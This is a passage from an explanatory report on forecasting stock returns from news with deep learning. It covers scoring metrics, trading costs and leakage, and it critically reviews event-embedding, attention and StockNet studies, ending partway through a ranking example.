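# Predicting stock moves from news with deep learning: ranking, calibration and out-of-sample evidence

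## What is being predicted, and how a forecast is scored

Predicting stock moves from news means using the text of a news item about a listed company to estimate how its share price will change over the following minutes, days or weeks. The text may be a headline, a press release or a full article. The quantity to forecast is usually a return, the percentage change in the share price over a stated period, including dividends. Since 2014 researchers have tried deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers that learn their own numerical description of the text from examples. The newest of these networks are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The forecasts interest investors, and economists use them to measure how fast prices absorb public information.

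Earlier work counted words. *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) sorted the words of a daily Wall Street Journal market column from 1984 to 1999 into 77 categories, and found that a pessimistic column preceded a fall in the whole market and then a reversal. *Textual analysis of stock market prediction using breaking financial news* (Schumaker and Chen, 2009) studied single companies, using 9,211 articles covering the S&P 500, an index of large US stocks. It estimated each stock's price twenty minutes after an article appeared with a support vector machine, a learning method older than deep learning.

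### One headline through a trading day

In December 2023, a headline about two US health insurers read "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked the language model GPT-4 whether the headline was good or bad for Humana's share price in the short term. GPT-4 answered that it was bad, because Humana's shareholders had lost the prospect of a takeover premium. A commercial sentiment score for the same headline was favorable to Humana.

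Suppose GPT-4 was right. The timeline below follows such a headline through the market, with invented times and prices.

| New York time | What happens | Price | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 p.m., day before | The market closes | 100.00 | |
| 7:30 a.m. | The headline appears; some pre-market trading is under way | about 97 | |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens | 96.00 | Overnight move: −4.0% |
| 4:00 p.m. | The market closes | 95.04 | Move after the open: −1.0% |
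| 4:00 p.m., next day | The market closes again | 94.50 | Further drift: −0.6% |

Multiplying the two parts of the first day's return gives 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504, a fall of just under 5%. Drift is any continued move in the direction of the news after the first reaction, so here it includes both the slide after the open and the next day's slide.

A trader who reads the headline at 7:30 and acts at the open can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them at 96.00 and buying them back later. Buying them back that afternoon at 95.04 earns 1% before costs. Only those who had sold before the news, and the few who managed to trade in the thin market before 9:30, benefited from the first 4% of the fall. Predicting the whole 5% fall shows that a model can interpret the news, but this trader can profit only from a prediction of the last 1%, which is much harder to make.

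Published results can look strong or modest depending on which part of the price move is scored. Lopez-Lira and Tang built a long-short portfolio from GPT-4's readings of overnight news, buying stocks with good news and shorting those with bad. From the previous close to the open, the portfolio gained on 93.3% of days, with an average return of 3.06%. From the open to the close, it gained on 58% of days, with an average return of 0.34%. About nine tenths of the combined move therefore came before a trader could act at the open, and Lopez-Lira and Tang call this overnight part non-tradable. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) splits the day at the same point for S&P 500 stocks in 2026. Three commercial models' readings of the morning's news correlated with the overnight move but had about zero correlation with the move after the open.

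A stock's price moves with the market and its sector as well as with its own news, so researchers often work with the abnormal return, the part left after they remove the market's move and usually the sector's. Dehkordi and colleagues subtract the market's return times the stock's usual sensitivity to the market, then do the same for the sector's return relative to the market. If the market fell 0.5% overnight, insurers fell 0.7%, and Humana's sensitivities are 1 and 0.5, then 0.6 points of Humana's 4% fall came from the market and sector rather than from Cigna, and the abnormal return is −3.4%.

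### Why little should be left, and why something might be

The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information because traders compete to profit from it. If many traders knew at 9:30 that a stock at 96.00 would end the day near 95.00, they would sell and push the price to 95.00 within minutes. Once trading has removed such predictable moves, prices should roughly follow a random walk around a slight upward trend. Tetlock takes this as the theoretical benchmark for daily prices, before accounting for the small frictions of real trading.

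Returns may still be predictable after news is public because some traders are slow to absorb it. In the theoretical model of Lopez-Lira and Tang, attentive traders grasp most of a news item at once, while inattentive traders take in only a fraction of it until later. The price is a weighted average of everybody's estimates. Suppose the news lowers a stock's value from 100 to 95. Attentive traders, with 80% of the weight, immediately value it at 95, while the rest still value it at 100. The price opens at 96 andslides toward 95 as the others catch up. Attentive traders could close the gap themselves, but trades unrelated to the news may move the price against them in the meantime. Economists call the incomplete first move underreaction. In the model, it is larger in small stocks, which fewer professionals follow, and after bad news, because selling short is costly. Both patterns appeared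 in the data. Of the 34 basis points (hundredths of one percent) a day that GPT-4's portfolio earned after the open, 26 came from the stocks it sold short.

Dehkordi and colleagues cite older evidence for the same view. Bernard and Thomas (1989) found that prices drift after earnings news, and Chan (2003) found that price moves with news tend to continue while moves without news tend to reverse. Dehkordi and colleagues also cite Fama's (1998) objection that studies find overreaction about as often as underreaction, and that both results are sensitive to the choice of method. Tetlock's newspaper column result supports Fama's objection. If the column's pessimism had carried new information about what companies were worth, the fall in prices would have lasted. The fall reversed, which suggests that the column tracked investors' mood.

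So theory allows a small edge, mostly where trading is expensive, and that edge shrinks as more people use it. A large reported edge should be treated as a possible error until someone has ruled that out.

### Direction, rank and probability

A forecast can be a direction (this stock will rise), an order (this stock will do better than that one) or a probability (this stock has a 60% chance of rising), and each type needs its own scoring method.

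For direction the natural score is accuracy, or hit rate: the share of forecasts with the right sign. It has a well-known weakness. If 55 of 100 stocks rise, a model that answers "up" every time is 55% accurate and knows nothing. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. Count the rises called correctly (TP), the falls called correctly (TN), the falls called as rises (FP) and the rises called as falls (FN). Then

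MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the predicted and actual directions, and runs from −1 to 1. The model that always predicts "up" makes the denominator zero, and by convention its MCC is 0. A model that correctly predicts 33 of the 55 rises and 22 of the 45 falls is also 55% accurate, but its MCC is about 0.09.

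Some papers instead report a portfolio's hit rate, which is the share of days on which the whole portfolio made money. Lopez-Lira and Tang, for example, report hit rates of 93.3% and 58%. Hit rates run higher than accuracy on single headlines because averaging over many stocks cancels much of the noise, so the two should never appear in the same column of a table.

The usual score for how well a forecast orders stocks is the information coefficient (IC). Each day, the researcher ranks the stocks by forecast and again by the return that followed, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The IC is usually the average of these daily correlations. For example, if the forecast ranks three stocks A, B, C and their returns rank them B, A, C, the day's IC is 0.5. Usage varies, and *AlphaDiverse* (2026), a paper on automated searches for trading signals, uses "IC" only for the correlation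 between the raw forecasts and returns and calls the correlation between rankings "rank IC".

A single day's IC is mostly noise unless it covers very many stocks. Coggin and Hunter (1983) warned in *Problems in Measuring the Quality of Investment Information* that an IC computed from 30 stocks varies by chance by plus or minus 0.35, while one computed from every stock on the New York Stock Exchange is unlikely to exceed 0.10. Averaging over days reduces the noise, but slowly. With 100 unrelated stocks a day, the chance variation in each day's IC has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so if the true IC is 0.02, it takes about 100 trading days for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero.

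A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of all the stocks to which it gives a 60% chance of rising, about 60% should rise. A model can rank stocks perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose that on each of 100 days stock A returns more than B, and B more than C. A model that states the same three probabilities every morning, highest for A and lowest for C, ranks the stocks correctly every day, even if those probabilities are far from the share of days on which each stock rises.

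| Stock | Stated chance of a rise | Days on which it rose, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55 |
| B | 80% | 51 |
| C | 70% | 47 |

The IC is 1 every day, and a portfolio that buys A and sells C short never has a losing day before costs. Yet the probabilities are too high by 35, 29 and 23 points, so anyone who used them to size a bet on A alone would bet far too much. A model that states 51% for every stock every day would match the overall frequency of rises exactly, but it would not rank the stocks.

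The same split appears in real data when the forecast is the size of a return rather than a probability. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained a small network to forecast hourly returns on 1,000 US stocks from past prices, without news. When they trained it to minimize squared error, its forecasts had less than 3% of the spread of actual returns, and its IC was 0.046. When they trained the same network to maximize the IC, the IC rose to 0.124, but the forecasts had 25 times the spread of actual returns.

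Squared error can also mislead because the average return over a short period is close to zero, which makes a model that always forecasts exactly zero very hard to beat. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, simulated a forecaster with some real skill and realistic noise. By their formula, it gets the direction right about 56% of the time, yet its squared error was worse than that of the constant zero forecast (1.079 against 1.007). At that level of noise, it would need to be right about 58% of the time to match the constant zero forecast. This is a good reason to score direction and order separately.

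### From correlation to hit rate

Correlations of 0.02 or 0.05 look negligible, and a formula helps in judging them. Suppose that the forecast and the return are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, with means of zero and correlation *r*. Then

hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Wan and colleagues prove the formula with a geometric argument that goes back to Sheppard in 1899. Dividing the forecast and the return by their standard deviations gives *U* and *V*, which have the same signs as the originals. Then *V* = *rU* + √(1 − *r*²) *W*, where *W* is standard normal noise independent of *U*. Plotted with *U* and *W* as axes, the cloud of outcomes is round, so the chance of landing in any wedge with its point at the center is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The outcomes with *U* and *V* both positive fill a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and those with both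 negative fill an identical wedge opposite. Adding the two angles and dividing by 2π gives the formula, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

*Breaking the Trend* (2025) sets out a second formula, from Acar (2003). Under the same assumptions, it gives the Sharpe ratio for a trader who buys when the forecast is positive and sells short when it is negative. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying a daily Sharpe ratio by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, converts it to an annual one.

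| Correlation | Hit rate | Annual Sharpe ratio, one stock traded daily, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 1.27 |

A hit rate of 51.6%, equivalent to an IC of about 0.05, can be valuable when it holds across many stocks. With 25 unrelated stocks, the Sharpe ratio would be five times that of a single stock, or a little over 3, which is very good for a fund. Real stocks move together, so the true gain is smaller, but this is why people in the field take an IC of 0.05 seriously. The same calculation can be used to check published results, since 65% accuracy on next-day moves implies a correlation of about 0.45.

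The formula is only a rough guide, partly because real returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Its *r* is the ordinary correlation rather than the rank correlation, although for jointly normal variables the two differ by only about 5% when they are small. An IC compares stocks with each other on the same day, so the matching hit rate is the share of correct forecasts about whether a stock will beat that day's average, rather than whether it will rise.

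### What trading costs take away

None of the scores so far include trading costs, and strategies built on news trade a lot because day-old headlines are of little use. Dehkordi and colleagues define turnover as the dollars traded per day for each dollar of capital. The break-even cost is the average return before costs divided by turnover. If a strategy earns 10 basis points a day before costs and trades twice its capital each day, it breaks even at a cost of 5 basis points per dollar traded.

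Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio earned its 34 basis points a day with turnover of about 190%. Dividing the return by the turnover gives a break-even cost of roughly 18 basis points, which fits their finding that the strategy still makes money at a cost of 10 basis points and loses it at 20. They charge costs per round trip, which covers a purchase and its later sale. Dehkordi and colleagues charge costs per side, so 10 basis points in their paper equals 20 in Lopez-Lira and Tang's.

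### Training, validation and test periods

A backtest, the simulation of a forecasting or trading rule on past data, means little if the model has already learned from the days on which it is scored. Researchers therefore divide the history into three consecutive periods. They fit the model on the training period, use the validation period to compare versions and pick one, and score that version on the test period. They should use the test period only once, because trying twenty versions on it and reporting the best turns it into a second validation period. Dehkordi and colleagues trained on July 2024 to June 2025, chose a version on the next two quarters, and tested it on January to July 2026.

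The scheme fails if there is leakage, which means that training or testing uses information that was not available when the forecast would have been made. For example, editors may update a market story through the day but keep its original morning time stamp, so that a "7:30 a.m." article describes the afternoon's prices. The resulting inflation of the score is called look-ahead bias.

Even when the data are clean, they are non-stationary: the news changes over time, and so does its relation to returns. A rule that was right in 2024 can be wrong in 2026. When a model's IC drops between validation and test, the researchers may have picked a version that did well in validation by luck, or the market may have changed, and they can't tell which from the two ICs alone.

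## Neural networks trained on news events and past price moves

A model that counts words receives the same input for "Microsoft sues Barnes & Noble" and "Barnes & Noble sues Microsoft", though the two headlines mean opposite things for each company's shares. To preserve who is suing whom, *Using Structured Events to Predict Stock Price Movement* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) represented each piece of news as an event tuple of actor, action, object and time. *Deep Learning for Event-Driven Stock Prediction* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) turned the tuples into embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar events lie close together, and fed a month of them into a deep network. It reported that the network correctly predicted the direction of the S&P 500 on 64.21% of test days. Much of the later work on news and stocks builds on that system.

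### From a headline to an event tuple

The Microsoft headline becomes (Microsoft, sues, Barnes & Noble, date). The date only serves to match the event with prices.

In the 2014 version, a parser finds the main verb of the sentence, and the program extends it to the longest phrase that fits a fixed grammatical pattern and occurs with enough different pairs of nouns in a large body of text. The actor is the nearest noun phrase on the left that contains the grammatical subject, and the event's object is the nearest one on the right that contains the grammatical object. For example, "Private sector adds 114,000 jobs in July" gives (Private sector, adds, 114,000 jobs). This method needs no predefined list of event types. The 2015 version takes candidate tuples from ReVerb, an existing extraction program, and discards those that do not contain the subject, verb and object found by a parser.

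Both systems rely mainly on headlines. Ding and colleagues predicted the index with 59.60% accuracy from headlines and 54.65% from article bodies on their development data (this report's validation period). They suggest that full articles yield too many irrelevant events.

Exact tuples hardly ever recur, which is a serious problem for any method that learns from repetition. To reduce this problem, the 2014 system replaced each verb with its class in the VerbNet dictionary and added partial tuples as features. For example, "Google acquired Wildfire" never occurs in the training data, but "Google bought stake in XunLei" does, and both reduce to Google plus a verb of getting. This fails when the wording differs more. "Nvidia fourth quarter results miss views" and "Delta profit didn't reach estimates" both report results below forecasts, but they share no actor, object or verb class.

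### From a tuple to an embedding

The 2015 system starts with word embeddings of 100 numbers each, learned from financial news. It averages the embeddings of the words in the actor, action and object separately, giving three vectors, O₁, P and O₂. A neural tensor network then combines these vectors in two stages.

A tensor here is a stack of matrices. The first one, T₁, joins the actor to the action. Each matrix in the stack produces one number,

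rᵢ = O₁ᵀ T₁⁽ⁱ⁾ P,

in which every entry of the actor's embedding multiplies every entry of the action's, with a learned weight for each pair. An ordinary network layer only adds its inputs together, so it would treat "Microsoft" and "sues" as separate contributions. The complete formula has an ordinary layer as well:

R₁ = tanh(O₁ᵀ T₁ P + W[O₁; P] + b)

A second tensor, T₂, combines the action and the object in the same way to produce R₂. A third, T₃, combines R₁ and R₂ into U, the embedding of the whole event. Because the actor passes through T₁ and the object through T₂, swapping Microsoft and Barnes & Noble changes U. Each tensor takes two vectors of 100 numbers and outputs a third, so it has a million weights (100 × 100 × 100).

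To train those weights, Ding and colleagues used more than 10 million events from Reuters and Bloomberg news. For each real tuple E the program makes a corrupted tuple Eʳ by replacing every word of the actor with a random word, so that Microsoft's lawsuit might become "Tuesday sues Barnes & Noble". The network gives each tuple a score f, and the loss is

max(0, 1 − f(E) + f(Eʳ)) + λ‖Φ‖²,

where Φ stands for all the weights and λ is 0.0001, a small penalty that keeps them from growing large. If the real tuple scores 0.8 and the corrupted one 0.3, the first term is 0.5 and the weights change. Once the real tuple leads by at least 1, the first term is zero and the program moves on to the next event.

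This stage doesn't use share prices. The network learns which actors plausibly go with which actions and objects, and events with interchangeable parts, such as Nvidia's miss and Delta's miss, end up close together. But "profit rises" and "profit falls" are about equally plausible for any company, so the loss doesn't separate good news from bad, and the network that forecasts prices has to learn that difference.

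### From a month of events to one forecast

The forecasting network takes the events of the past month, the past week and the past day as input. It first averages all the embeddings for a day into one. This is a drastic reduction for the index, since the test period has 35,603 events over about 190 trading days, and close to 190 events are reduced to 100 numbers each day.

For the month and the week, the network applies a convolution. A filter, which is a set of learned weights, slides along the sequence three days at a time, moving one day at each step and producing one number at each position. Over 30 days, each filter produces 28 numbers. Max pooling then keeps only the largest, so the network retains how strongly a pattern appeared at its peak but not on which day. The latest day's average skips both steps.

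The network joins the three results, passes them through one hidden layer and produces two outputs, one for a rise and one for a fall. The forecast is the direction with the larger output.

Ding and colleagues used Reuters and Bloomberg news from October 2006 to November 2013 and split it by date. The training set ended on June 18, 2012, the development set ended on February 21, 2013, and the test set covered February 22 to November 21, 2013. They compared their new system with their 2014 system and with a support vector machine that uses word counts, following Luss and d'Aspremont (2012).

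| System | Accuracy, S&P 500 index | Accuracy, average of 15 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 56.38% | 58.74% |
| Event tuples (2014) | 58.83% | 61.47% |
| Event embeddings and convolution (2015) | 64.21% | 65.48% |

On the development data, the same convolutional network reached 61.73% accuracy with plain word embeddings, 61.45% with raw tuples and 65.08% with event embeddings. This suggests that the gain came from the tensor network's embeddings of the tuples, since the raw tuples did no better than an average of the words.

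### How strong the 2015 evidence is

The index test covers only 190 days. An accuracy of 64.21% is 122 correct calls, and the 2014 system's 58.83% is about 112, a difference of about ten days. The standard error for 190 days is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy behind the 64.21% could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 57% to 71%.

Accuracy also needs a benchmark. The S&P 500 rose strongly in 2013, and a rule that predicted a rise every day would have been right more than half the time. Ding and colleagues do not report that rule's accuracy, but they do report a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.40 for their model. The rule would have an MCC of zero, so the model seems to do better than always predicting a rise.

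But 0.40 is surprisingly high for that accuracy. If a system makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other on a balanced test, its MCC is twice its accuracy minus one, here 0.28. The highest possible MCC comes when the correct calls divide evenly between rises and falls and every mistake is of the same kind. Putting those counts into the MCC formula gives

highest MCC = *a* / (2 − *a*),

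where *a* is the accuracy. For 64.21% that is 0.47. To reach 0.40, about nine mistakes in ten must point the same way. This is possible, but the paper does not give the counts that would settle it.

The 15-stock result rests on many more forecasts, around 2,850. Because stocks move together, these are equivalent to fewer independent forecasts, but luck is still a poor explanation for 65.48% accuracy. However, the figure is suspiciously high. Under the formula for normally distributed variables, it implies a correlation of about 0.47 between forecast and return, nearly ten times an IC of 0.05. The comparison is rough because accuracy, unlike an IC, also reflects success in predicting the market's general direction, and an upward trend helps any system that leans toward predicting rises. Fifteen companies are also a small sample. These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly all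 of it.

The trading simulation raises further doubts. A simulated trader buys or shorts $10,000 of each stock at the open and closes the position that evening. The trader takes profits early if a purchase gains 2% or a short sale gains 1%, but has no matching limit on losses. The average profit per stock in the test was $16,774, or 0.88% a trade if the system traded every day. An even mix of purchases and short sales could earn only about 1.5% a trade even if every one hit its limit, and a system that is wrong a third of the time should not get that close to the maximum. Ding and colleagues also mention no trading costs, and costs of 10 basis points per side would have taken about $3,800 of the profit.

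The simulation's benchmark is also strange. Over 1,000 trials on the development data, random buying and shorting lost $9,865 on average, and the paper calls the system's profit significant by comparison. Capping gains should not cause such a loss. If price moves within the day are unpredictable, frequent small gains offset rarer large losses, and a random trader roughly breaks even before costs. Either the simulation includes a charge that the paper does not describe, or it contains an error.

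The embeddings may also leak information from the test period. There are 366,262 events with known dates, but the embeddings were trained on more than 10 million events, and Ding and colleagues do not say whether all of those predate the test. The harm may be small because text from the test months contains no returns, but that text can still contain hints. If articles from mid-2013 repeatedly link a company to lawsuits and losses, its embedding moves closer to those of other troubled companies, which improves a forecast for March 2013.

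The closest independent check is *Leverage Financial News to Predict Stock Price Movements Using Word Embeddings* (Peng and Jiang, 2015), which used the same Reuters and Bloomberg archive but covered far more companies and tested on 9,911 cases from the second half of 2013. Its network combines recent prices with counts of 1,000 keywords, and uses a simple rule to track who did what. In "Apple slipped behind Samsung", Apple is the subject, so "slipped" counts against Apple and in favor of Samsung. Adding news to prices raised accuracy from 51.88% to 56.87%, still almost nine points below the other 2015 result for individual stocks. The methods differ, so this is not an exact replication, but the larger test deserves more trust. In *Sentiment Predictability for Stocks* (2017), networks that used event embeddings to predict individual stocks fitted their training data easily, but their accuracy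 on new cases was close to 50%.

### Adding background knowledge

Embeddings built from words alone are similar for different events described in similar words. "Steve Jobs quits Apple" resembles "John leaves Starbucks", although the first is news about a company's leadership and the second may be about a customer finishing a coffee. *Knowledge-Driven Event Embedding for Stock Prediction* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) added facts from YAGO, a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), using about 2,000 entities and 30,000 relations.

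A second tensor network learns to score true facts, such as that Steve Jobs created Apple, above corrupted ones. The two networks share embeddings of people and companies and train together on a combined loss that weights events at 0.4 and facts at 0.6. In principle, the forecasting network can then apply what it learned about one company to similar ones. If General Motors stock fell after a recall, and the graph records that Ford also makes cars, the network should treat a Ford recall as bad news for Ford.

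The new embeddings agreed slightly better with human judgments of which events are similar (a rank correlation of 0.616, up from 0.591). Accuracy on the index rose from 64.21% to 66.93% on the same test period as before, or about five more days predicted correctly. Even if the new system kept every correct call of the old one and added five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1 in 16.

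No single set of up-or-down forecasts can produce both the reported MCC of 0.5072 and the accuracy of 66.93%, because the highest possible MCC at that accuracy is 0.503. The discrepancy may be a slip or the result of averaging several runs, but it occurs in the same test series whose high MCC was the best defense of the 2015 result.

The 2016 paper defines a rise as a close above the same day's open, and it uses the previous day's news. The side-by-side comparison suggests that the earlier scores used the same definition. If so, all the scores concern the move after the open, where Dehkordi and colleagues found about zero correlation in 2026.

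### Attention over a sequence of news

Averaging a day's events gives a takeover the same weight as a routine price report. In *Listening to Chaotic Whispers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2017) replaced the average with attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each item. Their system represents each article by the average of its word embeddings instead of by event tuples. It gives each article a relevance score between 0 and 1, then turns the day's scores into weights that add up to one. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, then processes ten days of news in both directions. A second layer of attention weights the days.

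Articles about analysts' forecasts and major events got the highest weights, and articles that only quote a share price got the lowest. But no article can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another from the same day, because the weights are proportional to the exponential of scores between 0 and 1.

Training also moves from easy cases to hard ones. At first, the program ignores cases where the network's error is above a threshold, and among the rest it gives more weight to those with smaller errors. The threshold then rises until the hard cases are included. This is meant to keep days with vague or scarce news from distorting what the network learns early on.

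The data cover 2,527 Chinese stocks and 425,250 articles that mention them, and the test ran from May 2016 to March 2017. The system predicted whether a stock would fall by more than 0.41%, rise by more than 0.87% or land in between. These thresholds split the data into three nearly equal classes. The system was right 47.8% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. A portfolio of the 40 stocks it ranked highest each day returned 61.1% a year after a 0.3% cost per trade, while the average stock returned 4%.

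The 61.1% return is enormous, and the return before costs would have been even larger. If the portfolio replaced half its stocks each day, costs alone would have consumed over 35% of its capital a year. The 61.1% is also the best result from four portfolio sizes. Hu and colleagues trained their word embeddings on the whole dataset, including the test months, so information from the test period definitely leaked into training. As with the 2015 system, nobody knows how much this helped.

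A different way of linking articles gave similar accuracy. Ma, Zong and Wang (2020), in *A Novel Distributed Representation of News (DRNews) for Stock Market Predictions*, built a network connecting articles that share companies, actions or other key terms, and learned embeddings from it. Their accuracy was 46.24% on their own three-way forecast of market moves.

### StockNet and the missing small moves

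*Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices* (Xu and Cohen, 2018) introduced StockNet and a dataset that became a common benchmark. The dataset covers 88 US stocks in 2014 and 2015 and uses tweets instead of news articles.

StockNet attributes part of each day's price move to a hidden factor. The network estimates the factor's mean and spread from tweets and recent prices, then uses both to predict the move. During training, it makes a second estimate of the factor with the actual move as an extra input. The loss penalizes the gap between the two estimates, which pushes the first closer to the second. The network also predicts the moves of the preceding days in a five-day window, which provides additional training targets.

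On 3,720 test cases from the last quarter of 2015, StockNet was right 58.23% of the time, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.081. Using only tweets, it had the same accuracy and an MCC of 0.072. Using only prices, it had an accuracy of 54.96% and an MCC of 0.016. Xu and Cohen also tested the attention network of Hu and colleagues on their data, and it was right 57.64% of the time, with an MCC of 0.052.

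These accuracies need correcting because the dataset leaves out every day on which a stock moved between −0.5% and 0.55%, which is 38.72% of all cases. The aim was to study moves large enough to show up in tweets, but a trader cannot know in the morning which stocks will barely move. If StockNet is right half the time on the missing days, its accuracy over all days is about 55%.

Rises and falls are almost evenly split in the dataset as a whole, but they cannot be in the test quarter. An accuracy of 58.23% with an MCC of only 0.072 is possible only if one direction is more common and the model favors it. These scores imply that the more common direction makes up at least 57% of the test cases, so always predicting it would have come within about one point of StockNet's accuracy. The MCC is therefore the better guide to StockNet's predictive ability, and an MCC of 0.08 indicates a weak relation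 between predicted and actual moves.

Albada and Sonola (2025), in *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers*, tested newer networks on this benchmark, including a language model trained on tweets. They first ran the original StockNet code, but their comparison uses its published scores rather than those from their own run. Their 13 reported configurations had test accuracies from 48.3% to 56.9%, all below StockNet's 58.23%. The configuration with the best MCC, 0.111, was right only 48.3% of the time, which again is possible only when the classes are uneven. Some training runs produced a network that predicted a rise almost every time or a fall almost every time. The highest published scores they list for the dataset, 60.5% accuracy and an MCC of 0.195, come from a system that adds known links between companies.

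### Detecting corporate events within the minute

Daily data don't show how fast prices react within the day. *Trade the Event* (Zhou, Ma and Liu, 2021) forecasts from the minute the news is published. Its system looks for 11 kinds of corporate event, such as acquisitions, clinical trial results and share buybacks, and trades on all but ordinary dividends. It sells short on a dividend cut or a reverse stock split (which merges several shares into one) and buys on the other events it trades. These directions are fixed in advance, and no part of the system learns from returns.

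The detector builds on BERT, a language model from 2018. One layer labels each word as belonging to one of the events or to none. A second layer uses those labels and a summary of the whole article to estimate the probability of each event. The second layer matters for text like "Apple announces the completion of the recently announced stock repurchase program", where the words match an event but there is no new event.

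The accompanying dataset, EDT, has two main parts. The training part contains 9,721 articles in which human annotators marked the events. The backtest part contains 303,893 press releases from March 2020 to May 2021, with publication times to the minute and, where available, the prices that followed.

The system made 3,118 trades and held each for one day. The average return was 1.74%, but only 54.5% of trades broke even or made a profit, so the average depended on a minority of large gains. Trading on a simple sentiment score returned 0.06% a trade. Acquisitions were the most frequent event, and the 960 trades on them returned 2.15% on average. Trades on special dividends returned 4.76% on average, but there were only 29 of them.

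These results assume a purchase at the opening price of the minute in which the release appeared. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with the closing price of the same minute, the average return fell from 1.74% to −0.07%.

Even the 1.74% may not have been available to the fastest trader. A release stamped 11:23 could have come out at 11:23:40, but the opening price for that minute dates from 11:23:00, before anyone could have read the release. Timestamps to the minute are too coarse to distinguish a quick reaction from look-ahead bias. The result is still among the most useful in this literature because it shows that a system can correctly identify important news and have no profitable trade left a minute later.

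### Whether the scores held

None of these studies reruns the 2015 system on its original test days, so it is still unknown whether its score of 64.21% can be reproduced. Later work reports a range of scores for similar tasks.

| Study | Test | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2015 | Index, about 190 days | 64.21% | 0.40 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2015 | 15 stocks, same days | 65.48% | 0.41 |
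| Peng and Jiang | 9,911 cases, same archive | 56.87% | not given |
| Ding and colleagues, 2016 | Index, about 190 days | 66.93% | 0.51, not possible |
| Xu and Cohen | 3,720 cases without small moves | 58.23% | 0.08 |
| Albada and Sonola | StockNet data, 13 configurations | 48.3% to 56.9% | 0.01 to 0.11 |

Recent systems score lower than the early ones despite much better language models. *TRACE* (2026), which searches a knowledge graph for chains of evidence about a stock, reports 55.1% accuracy in predicting the next day's direction. The methods it is compared with range from 51.7% for past price momentum to 54.4% for an agent built on a language model. Their precision and recall imply that stocks rose in about 52% of the cases, so *TRACE* is about three percentage points more accurate than always predicting a rise.

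Adding news to a network that already has prices does not reliably help. *Impact of LLMs news Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction* (2026) compares several price networks with and without sentiment scores from language models, over ten runs each. It measures AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen rise a higher score than a randomly chosen fall. For one common network, AUC rose from 0.545 without news to 0.562 with it, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.066 across the runs without news. Most of the other differences were also small.

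*Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?* (2026) corrects and replaces the results of its first version, which described a new network for forecasting returns from past prices. On the original test window, always predicting a rise had beaten the network on direction, and always predicting a return of zero had beaten it on error, but the first version reported neither comparison. The new test, which fixed the analysis in advance and controlled for leakage, found no benefit from adding the attention mechanism to a standard network.

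Li, Qiao and Zheng (2025) gave event tuples a much better test in *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability*. They used GPT-3.5 to extract about 6.2 million events, covering 4,355 US stocks, from 20 years of articles in major newspapers. Each event's embedding is the actor plus the action minus the object, so swapping the actor and object still changes it. Attention then weighs up to 30 events a day for each stock, together with an embedding of the stock, because the same event can help one company and hurt another. In their results, "Walmart raises wages" counted mostly in favor of a stock, but sometimes against it.

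They trained on about five years of data at a time, tested on the next year, then moved the window forward, which gives 15 test years from 2008 to 2022. In each round they learned the event embeddings from scratch using only the training years, which rules out a source of leakage that the 2015 paper leaves open. Information from the test years could still leak in through GPT-3.5, which had learned from text written during most of them.

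A portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the fifth with the lowest earned 10.93% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78. The same test returned 8.59% with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, and 2.12% with general-purpose BERT. Portfolios based on word-count or commercial sentiment scores earned almost nothing or lost money. The structure of events therefore seems to add information beyond tone, in a test covering a far longer period than the nine months of 2013.

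The edge is small and short-lived, though. A return of 10.93% a year is about 4 basis points a day, compared with the 34 that Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio earned after the open. If this portfolio trades as heavily as theirs, trading costs of a little over 2 basis points per dollar traded would cancel its return. When Li and colleagues delayed each trade by one day, the annual return was −3.1%.

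## Training models to rank stocks, and testing the ranking with portfolios

The 2015 network of Ding and colleagues predicted whether each stock would rise or fall. If a model predicts rises for 1,200 of 2,000 stocks, an investor who wants to buy only 100 still needs a ranking to choose them.

The return on a long-short portfolio depends almost entirely on ranking the stocks correctly. Suppose a trader buys a dollar of stock A and shorts a dollar of stock B, and then the market falls, taking A down 1% and B down 3%. A forecast that A would rise was wrong, but the trader still gains two cents, because the market's effect on the two positions cancels out and A did better than B.

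Training a network to estimate each stock's return as closely as possible doesn't guarantee that it will rank the stocks well. *Temporal Relational Ranking for Stock Prediction* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an invented example of three stocks.

| | A | B | C | Mean squared error | Gain from the top-ranked stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price change | +30 | +10 | −50 | | |
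| Method 1 | +50 | −10 | −50 | 267 | 30 |
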